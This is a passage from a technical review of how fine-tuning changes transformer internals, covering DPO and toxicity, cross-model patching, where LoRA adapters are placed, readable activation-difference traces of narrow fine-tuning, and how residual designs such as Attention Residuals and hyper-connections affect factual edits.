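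The four groups explain less than they may appear to. In GPT-2 Medium, they contain 57,501 of the 98,304 units, so setting them to their tuned values reproduces more than half of all feed-forward activations. The procedure also leaves out the units that moved towards toxicity, which helps explain why the patched model is less toxic than the trained one in two cases.

Both papers study the mechanism of DPO, which is a separate question from how well it protects a model in use. They agree that the training leaves the model's ability to write toxic text in place. Yang and colleagues add strong evidence that lowering the activations of a few units is only a small part of how DPO works, at least outside GPT-2. However, a unit's activation after tuning depends on every attention and feed-forward layer below it. Copying the tuned activations therefore shows that feed-forward units carry the effect,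 but changes to attention weights could still have caused much of it.

### Putting a tuned model's activations into its base

Cross-model patching is activation patching between two models instead of two prompts. If a base model improves when it receives one component's output from the tuned model, that output carries some of the gain. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) applied this to Llama-7B and two versions of it fine-tuned only on arithmetic. The task was to read a list of seven objects and the boxes they are in, then name the object in a given box. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on this task from 0.66 to 0.82.

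The researchers first found 72 attention heads that were enough to give the base model its full accuracy. Some heads at the box labels and at the last position find the right object's position and pass it on. This changes the queries of the value fetchers, which are other heads at the last position that attend to the object and copy it to the output. The same 72 heads did the same jobs in the tuned models and reached an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.73 on their own. The tuned models' own circuits had 175 heads.

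Copying the value fetchers' outputs from either tuned model into the base model recovered the whole gain, and copying the outputs of the heads that transmit position recovered much of it. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthened a mechanism the base model already had.

The value fetchers come last in the chain, so their outputs contain the effects of every change below them. A better position signal would improve those outputs even if the value fetchers' own weights had not changed. The search covered only attention heads and left all feed-forward layers in place. The gain therefore passes through these heads, but feed-forward layers may have produced part of it.

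*Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) replaced the singular vectors of BERT's fine-tuned weight matrices with those of the pretrained model and kept the fine-tuned singular values. Performance changed little, for both attention and feed-forward matrices. This is consistent with the idea that fine-tuning reuses structure already in the pretrained weights, but the replacement would also have little effect if fine-tuning had hardly rotated the singular vectors.

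Exchanging weights separates the effects of attention and feed-forward layers better than exchanging activations does. *Represented but misread* (2026) used this method to study an ability to discriminate that had declined after post-training. In the Apertus model, restoring the base model's attention layers in the first eight blocks raised the discrimination score by 0.17, and restoring the feed-forward layers raised it by 0.18. Restoring both raised it by 0.59, far more than the sum, although the uncertainty around each figure is wide. The two sets of changes seem to depend on each other, which makes it hard to assign each a fixed share of the effect. In OLMo 2, restoring the feed-forward layers of the first sixteen blocks was almost enough to recover the ability, while restoring attention recovered only part of it.

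Other behaviours depend on which tokens the attention heads attend to. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studied how strongly cues in a prompt bias a model's answer. It exchanged only the attention patterns of the middle layers between two training checkpoints, which moved the bias about 72% of the way to the other checkpoint's level in Tulu and about 61% in OLMo. In Tulu, exchanging the patterns in either of two random sets of layers that included layer 17 had about as large an effect, so the middle layers were not the only ones that mattered.

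Attention can also carry a tuned behaviour from earlier positions to the answer. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, took the keys and values that a tuned model had computed for the earlier text and copied them into its base model. For some behaviours, such as answering in German, the base model then behaved like the tuned one. The effect was concentrated at a few positions, and the system prompt and the fixed markers of the chat format had a disproportionate influence.

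### Adapters on attention, on feed-forward layers, or on both

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes the comparison with rank-one edits exact. It freezes the original matrix and trains only an added sum,

$$W' = W + \gamma\sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i\,a_i^\top ,$$

where $r$ is the adapter's rank and $\gamma$ a fixed scale. An adapter of rank 128 is thus a sum of 128 rank-one edits. Researchers can choose which matrices get an adapter, which allows a direct comparison of sites.

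Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and colleagues, compared adapters on attention, on feed-forward layers and on both. In Llama-3.1-8B, rank-256 attention adapters did worse than rank-128 feed-forward adapters, although the two had nearly the same number of trainable parameters (0.25 billion and 0.24 billion). Adding attention adapters to the feed-forward ones did not improve results further. The findings were similar in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and when training used reinforcement learning on maths problems.

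The article's tentative explanation concerns gradients. In a short training run, a step on example $j$ changes the prediction on example $i$ roughly in proportion to the dot product of their gradients,

$$K(i,j) = g_i\cdot g_j = \sum_{\text{layers } \ell} g_i^{(\ell)}\cdot g_j^{(\ell)} ,$$

where $g_i$ now stands for the gradient with respect to all the weights. The layers with the most parameters usually contribute most to this sum, and those are the feed-forward layers. Adapters on attention alone therefore learn differently from full fine-tuning, whatever their rank. This argument concerns how fast each site learns and makes no assumption about where a model stores facts.

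Later tests mostly agree that adapting the feed-forward layers works better than adapting attention alone. *Method comparison*, by the developers of the widely used adapter library peft, gave feed-forward matrices rank 10 and the query and value matrices rank 32 to match the number of parameters. The attention version reached 48.2% accuracy, and *Method comparison* reports a clear improvement with the feed-forward version. In *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026), adapters had to memorize documents. Attention-only adapters scored 0.02 to 0.09 lower than feed-forward ones on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the reference answer. With no document in the prompt, feed-forward adapters scored 0.207 on questions about stories, and adapters on all layers scored 0.208.

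The gap can nearly disappear under a different budget. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), which writes new information into a model's existing weights, reports scores per unit of storage budget of 117 for attention and 118 for whole feed-forward layers.

The order is reversed in one study of vision transformers. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) trained a model separately on eight image tasks and added the weight changes together. In the smallest model, attention adapters scored 73.95, feed-forward adapters 69.19, and adapters on both 73.03. These scores also depend on how much the changes interfere with one another when added, so feed-forward adapters might have learned each task well but scored lower because of greater interference.

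### Where the weights change and where the effect travels

Such comparisons of task performance by site show only where training can make a useful change. The study of document memory concludes from them that feed-forward layers hold what a model has learned, but they do not establish this. As with factual edits, the effect of changing one kind of layer may then travel through the other kind.

*Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) studied a model with adapters only on the query, key and value matrices. When the researchers intervened on one layer's output at a time and measured the shift in the predictions, feed-forward layers accounted for 58.4% of the total effect and attention for 41.6%. The changed attention outputs had entered the residual stream, and feed-forward layers had processed them further. The feed-forward share stayed between 57.3% and 59.5% for Chinese, English, code and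 dialogue. Such a stable share may partly reflect how much feed-forward layers matter in that model regardless of the fine-tuning.

The size of a weight update is also an unreliable guide to how much a layer matters. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared the updates that Bengali training and safety training made to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Bengali training changed attention most in the lower and upper layers, and in the higher layers it changed the feed-forward weights more than safety training did. The study infers that language and safety depend on different parts of the model. But in the toxicity experiments, tiny updates changed behaviour substantially, so a layer with small updates may still matter a great deal.

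Comparing updates with changes in the stream doesn't solve this problem. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that in OLMo2-13B, the larger a layer's update, the less similar its representations before and after training tended to be (a correlation of −0.79). But the stream at any layer also contains the changes from all the layers below it, so the correlation cannot show that a layer's own update altered its representations.

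### A constant shift on unrelated text

Training a model on a narrow subject can change its residual stream even on text unrelated to that subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 narrowly tuned models, based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each tuned model and its original on 10,000 ordinary texts and averaged the difference between the two streams at the middle layer, separately for each of the first five tokens.

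When the researchers translated these averages into tokens, 20% to 80% of the top 20 were relevant to the training subject. Adding the average difference to the residual stream also made the tuned models write text like their training data. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. With the vector added, its response to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist included a "cozy cat coffee".

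A language model acting as an automated investigator identified the broad aim of the training in 91% of the models when it had these results and could send five prompts to each model. Without the results, it identified the aim in 39%, even with 50 prompts.

The gradient formula suggests how such a shift arises. If all the training examples are about baking, many of them push the output in a common direction $\bar g$. The inputs to a layer also tend to share a component across all kinds of text, so $k_p\cdot k$ stays positive even on unrelated text. Together, the gradient steps then make the layer add roughly the same extra vector to the residual stream on any text, much like a steering vector built into the weights.

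Minder and colleagues also see the shift as a kind of overfitting, and they tested this by removing it. With $\bar\delta$ for the average difference, they replaced only the tuned stream's component along $\bar\delta$ with the base model's:

$$h' = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{tuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}.$$

The loss on the training data rose in all three models, so the shift had helped there. On ordinary text, the loss fell in the Qwen and Llama models. It rose slightly in the Gemma model, but about as much as when the researchers replaced the component along a control direction.

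Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the shift. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, the investigator's average grade fell below the level given for identifying the broad subject. In a small Llama model, adding one part ordinary text to ten parts training data removed the readable trace, but the model also learned the intended false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

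The signal may become harder to read in the stream before it disappears from the output. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) subtracted the base model's logits from the tuned model's on ordinary text and counted which tokens rose most often. Their method found more relevant tokens than the stream method at every mixing ratio they tried, even with twice as much ordinary text as training data mixed in. For a model trained on false facts about baking and programming, one group of tokens was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, like the headings of the training documents. The shift can therefore reflect the format of the training data as well as its subject.

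A constant steering vector also describes only part of what training changes, because the size of the change can depend on the prompt. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studied models trained to play a game in which they hint at a secret word. Training shifted their activations about three to five times as much on prompts from the training domain as on neutral prompts.

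*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) multiplies the average difference by an estimate of the base model's Jacobian before applying the final readout, to include the response of later layers. The estimate uses the base model's weights, so it leaves out whatever training changed in those later layers.

Neither method separates the effects of attention layers from those of feed-forward layers, because the difference at the middle layer is the sum of every change below it. To estimate how much each contributes, one could restore only the base model's attention weights and measure the average difference again, then repeat the test restoring only its feed-forward weights.

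## Models whose residual stream is wired differently

In a standard transformer, the feed-forward layer reads what attention has just written, and each write stays in the stream with a coefficient of one. Some models change one of these rules, and others change the feed-forward activation function. These models help show which findings about edits depend on the standard design.

### Parallel blocks

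The GPT-NeoX models, which include the Pythia suite, compute both layers of a block from the same input:

$$x_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell\big(N_1(x_{\ell-1})\big) + \mathrm{FF}_\ell\big(N_2(x_{\ell-1})\big).$$

An attention edit in block 10 therefore cannot affect the feed-forward layer in the same block. Adding a vector to the attention output has the same effect as adding it to the feed-forward output, because later layers receive only the sum of the two.

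In a parallel model, the blocks after an edit also respond to it in fewer ways. If $J_a$ and $J_m$ are the Jacobians of a block's attention and feed-forward layers, a standard block multiplies a small incoming change by $I + J_a + J_m + J_mJ_a$. A parallel block lacks the last term, which is the feed-forward layer's response to the change in the attention layer's output. A feed-forward unit that turns "France" into "Paris" must therefore be in a later block than the attention head that brings "France" to the last position.

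Oskin did not test models with parallel blocks because all his readings assume the sequential order, so his single-unit installs have no counterpart in these models. Other results do carry over to them: ROME works in GPT-NeoX 20B, MEMIT works in GPT-J, and Pythia models show self-repair. Neither factual editing nor self-repair therefore requires a feed-forward layer to read what attention writes in the same block. It remains unclear how much the feed-forward layer's response to that write adds in standard models, because the models in these studies also differ in size and training data.

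### Units that never switch off

In the installs described earlier, a feed-forward unit was more precise than an attention channel, partly because a unit can stay near zero on unrelated text. Whether it can do so depends on its activation function. Oskin trained several versions of his 12-layer model that differ only in the feed-forward unit. The original uses GELU, whose output falls until the input reaches about −0.75 and then rises, so two different inputs can produce the same output. With sigmoid and softplus, a larger input always gives a larger output.

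Order-preserving units are easier to interpret. Oskin used each unit's weights to list the inputs that drive it. For order-preserving units, the whole list was as accurate as his method allows. For GELU units, the first few inputs were fairly accurate, but accuracy over the longer list fell below chance. ReLU, which preserves order only among positive inputs, also made units easier to interpret, but it made the model less accurate.

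Sigmoid and softplus never output exactly zero, which is a drawback for editing. Suppose a sigmoid unit adds 4 logits to "Rome" when its output is 1. On unrelated text that gives it an input of 0, its output is 0.5, so it still adds 2 logits. On matching text that gives it an input of 3, it adds 3.8. The edit needs a second part to cancel the 2 logits, such as a constant write of −2 logits. The combined edit then adds nothing on the unrelated text and 1.8 logits on the matching text.

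A sigmoid unit thus has the same weakness as an attention head's value path, so at least part of the precision of feed-forward edits comes from the activation function. Oskin's comparison with ROME used only the GELU model, so it doesn't show whether rank-one edits have the same weakness in a sigmoid model.

### Attention Residuals

*Attention Residuals* (2026), a technical report by the Kimi Team at Moonshot AI, replaces the running sum with a weighted average. Number the attention and feed-forward layers in a single sequence, and let $v_0$ be the embedding and $v_i$ the output of layer $i$. The input to layer $l$ is

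$$h_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\alpha_{i\to l}\,v_i, \qquad \alpha_{i\to l} = \mathrm{softmax}_i\big(q_l\cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i)\big),$$

where $q_l$ is a learned vector that is the same for every token. The weights still vary between tokens because the outputs do.

If an edit adds $w$ to the output of layer $k$, the input to a later layer changes by

$$\alpha_{k\to l}\,w \;+\; \sum_i \Delta\alpha_{i\to l}\,\tilde v_i \;+\; \sum_{i>k}\alpha_{i\to l}\,\Delta v_i ,$$

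where $\tilde v_i$ are the outputs in the edited run. The first term is the edit itself, scaled by the weight that layer $l$ gives to layer $k$. The second comes from changes in the weights, and the third from the responses of the layers in between.

A later layer can therefore almost remove an edit from its input by giving it very little weight, without writing its negative, and a still later layer can give it more weight again. Scaling up an existing write doesn't change its weight, because RMSNorm removes the length before the model computes the weights, but adding a vector in a new direction can raise or lower the weight.

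A small example has an embedding, an edited write and up to three later writes, all of length one and at right angles to each other. The edit does not change the later writes. Under learned recombination, successive layers give the edited write scores of −2, 0 and 2, and everything else a score of 0. The edited write's share is its length in a layer's input after that input is normalized to length one.

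| Later layers that have written | Plain addition: coefficient / share | Learned recombination: weight / share |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 / 0.58 | 0.06 / 0.10 |
| Two | 1 / 0.50 | 0.25 / 0.50 |
| Three | 1 / 0.45 | 0.65 / 0.97 |

The two designs give the same normalized input when the weights are equal, as in the second row, but differ widely in the other rows. Under plain addition, the write's share of the input can only fall unless a layer writes more in the same direction. Under learned recombination, the share drops almost to zero and then rises until the write dominates the input, although no layer has added to it. If a final vector pointing entirely towards "Rome" gave that token a logit of 4, the last row would give 1.8 under plain addition and 3.9 under learned recombination.

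Storing every output takes a lot of memory in a large model, so the Kimi Team also built a version that adds outputs normally within groups of layers and takes the weighted average of the group totals. An edit in a finished group gets the same weight as everything else in that group. Their largest model has 48 billion parameters and 54 layers in nine groups.

When this model and an ordinary counterpart were trained, the layers' outputs grew larger with depth in the ordinary model, but in the grouped model they grew only within each group and then fell back. Later layers therefore seem to need larger writes because each output is simply added to the stream, and a late edit in the grouped model should not need the extra length.

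Old writes also remained useful. In a smaller 16-block model, letting each layer read all earlier outputs lowered the loss from 1.766 to 1.737. When each layer could read only the embedding and the last eight outputs, the loss was 1.764, so almost all of the benefit came from reading older outputs.

### Which earlier writes a layer uses

The weights $\alpha$ show how much of each earlier write a layer receives. Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, tested whether they also show which writes matter. He used a 0.6-billion-parameter model, trained from scratch with the grouped design, and 200 synthetic prompts, each a list of key-value pairs followed by a question about one key's value. For each kind of source, he set its weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and measured the drop in the log-probability of the right answer.

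| Source | Attention layers: average weight / drop when removed | Feed-forward layers: average weight / drop when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.20 / 0.13 | 0.23 / 6.38 |
| Older groups | 0.37 / 1.89 | 0.08 / −0.19 |
| Last finished group | 0.10 / 0.02 | 0.09 / 0.06 |
| Current group | 0.34 / 2.44 | 0.60 / 1.25 |

The weight of a source poorly predicted the effect of removing it. Feed-forward layers gave the current group more than twice the weight of the embedding, but removing the embedding did five times as much damage. Nearly all of that damage came from the first third of the layers, where there are few sources and removing one is a drastic change.

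Only attention layers depended on older groups, mostly in the last third of the model. The Kimi Team had seen a similar pattern in the weights of their own models, where attention layers used a wider range of earlier outputs than feed-forward layers, which used mostly recent ones. In such a model, an early edit may reach late layers mainly through attention, even at the token position where the edit was made.

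As a control, Javadov loaded an ordinary model of the same size into the same code, with fixed weights that favour the current group regardless of the text. The weights he read off reproduced that rule. Such weights are informative only if the model has learned them in training.

Javadov studied one trained model on one artificial task, and the model was right only 54% of the time. He also removed routes but did not add a vector or edit a layer's weights, so whether an edit survives under this design is still only predicted from the equation.

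The released 48-billion-parameter Kimi Linear checkpoint can't be used to test the grouped design because it still uses ordinary addition, as Raschka notes in *Attention Residuals*, a short explainer. The 80-billion-parameter model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) does use the grouped design, with eight layers per group.

### Hyper-connections

Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, keep several streams side by side at each position, usually four. Let $X_\ell$ hold one stream per row. Counting attention and feed-forward layers separately again, the update is

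$$X_{\ell+1} = H^{\text{res}}_\ell X_\ell + (H^{\text{post}}_\ell)^\top\, F_\ell\big(H^{\text{pre}}_\ell X_\ell\big).$$

The row $H^{\text{pre}}$ combines the streams into one input for the layer $F_\ell$, and $H^{\text{post}}$ sets how much of the layer's output each stream receives. The matrix $H^{\text{res}}$ mixes the streams with one another.

If an edit adds $w$ to the output of layer $k$, the part of the later state that comes directly from the edit is

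$$H^{\text{res}}_{\ell-1}\cdots H^{\text{res}}_{k+1}\,(H^{\text{post}}_k)^\top w .$$

These matrices combine whole streams without mixing the entries within them, so the vector $w$ keeps its direction and only the amount of it in each stream changes.

Without limits on the mixing, that amount can grow very large. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured the combined mixing matrices of a model with 27 billion parameters and found amplification of up to about 3,000 times, as well as a sudden rise in loss during training. Their manifold-constrained version, from DeepSeek, requires every $H^{\text{res}}$ to be doubly stochastic, meaning its entries are non-negative and each row and column sums to one. Mixing then leaves the total amount of $w$ over all streams unchanged. In practice the constraint holds only approximately, and the largest amplification was about 1.6. The entries of $H^{\text{pre}}$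 and $H^{\text{post}}$ are also non-negative, so routing alone cannot reverse the sign of an edit.

Suppose a model has two streams, and each mixer keeps 90% of a stream in place and passes 10% to the other. If an edit writes $w$ only to the first stream, then after three mixers the first stream holds $0.756\,w$ and the second holds $0.244\,w$. A layer that reads only the second stream would receive none of the edit before the first mixer and about a quarter of it after the third.

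*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two released DeepSeek models that use the constrained design: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion. Zhao, Li and colleagues examined the 43-block Flash model in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026). They also list two related models: Tencent's Hy4-preview, which has four streams but no mixing between them, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has four branches with gates.

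In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, most mixing took place in blocks 0 to 21. Replacing the mixers in those blocks with the identity matrix raised perplexity by 41%, compared with 1.9% for blocks 22 to 42. In the upper half, a write therefore stays almost entirely in the streams that first received it, much as in a standard model. The mixers depend on the text, so an edit could change them, but fixing each early mixer at its average raised perplexity by 0.2%. A very strong edit might still change them more than ordinary text does.

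Even without mixing, later layers may not read much from the stream that contains an edit. A typical layer took most of its input from about two streams, usually the first two in the lower half of the model and the other two in the upper half. An early edit in the first stream therefore probably depends on the early mixers to reach many late layers.

Attention layers also spread their writes over fewer streams than feed-forward layers do. The effective number of streams was 1.3 for attention and 1.6 for feed-forward writes in the lower half of the model, and 1.8 and 2.4 in the upper half. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the two largest write weights for each token, accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 96% to 58%, so the smaller weights matter too.

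Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, looked for redundancy between streams in a model with 781 million parameters. They set two of the four streams to zero, restored one, and measured how much of the change in the token distribution this undid. With streams 1 and 3 removed, restoring stream 3 recovered 82% and restoring stream 1 recovered 67%. The same edit can therefore have different effects in different streams. They kept the routing matrices at their original values, so the experiment doesn't measure any effect an edit has by changing the routing.

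### Moving factual edits to the new designs

No one seems to have published tests of ROME or MEMIT on Attention Residuals or hyper-connections. Peng and colleagues could not repeat the usual causal tracing of facts because their model answered only 65 of 21,919 prompts correctly. The DeepSeek models are large enough to answer far more, but they are mixture-of-experts models, which makes it harder to choose a matrix to edit.

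ROME should need little change in principle, because its search for a new write runs through the rest of the model, whatever the wiring.

MEMIT relies more heavily on plain addition, because it splits the change needed at the last edited layer among several layers. Under Attention Residuals, the stream there could include an edited layer's output with a weight of only 0.1, so a share of 1 unit would arrive as 0.1. MEMIT would have to divide the share by the weight, and the weight may change once the edit alters the direction of the layer's output.

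With hyper-connections, the target would consist of four vectors, one for each stream, but a layer can only add multiples of a single vector to the streams. One layer generally cannot produce all four target vectors this way, so the search would have to optimize the layer's write directly, as ROME does. Steering vectors raise a similar problem. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average cosine similarity between two streams at the same position was 0.40, so a direction that represents "Rome" in one stream may represent something else in another.
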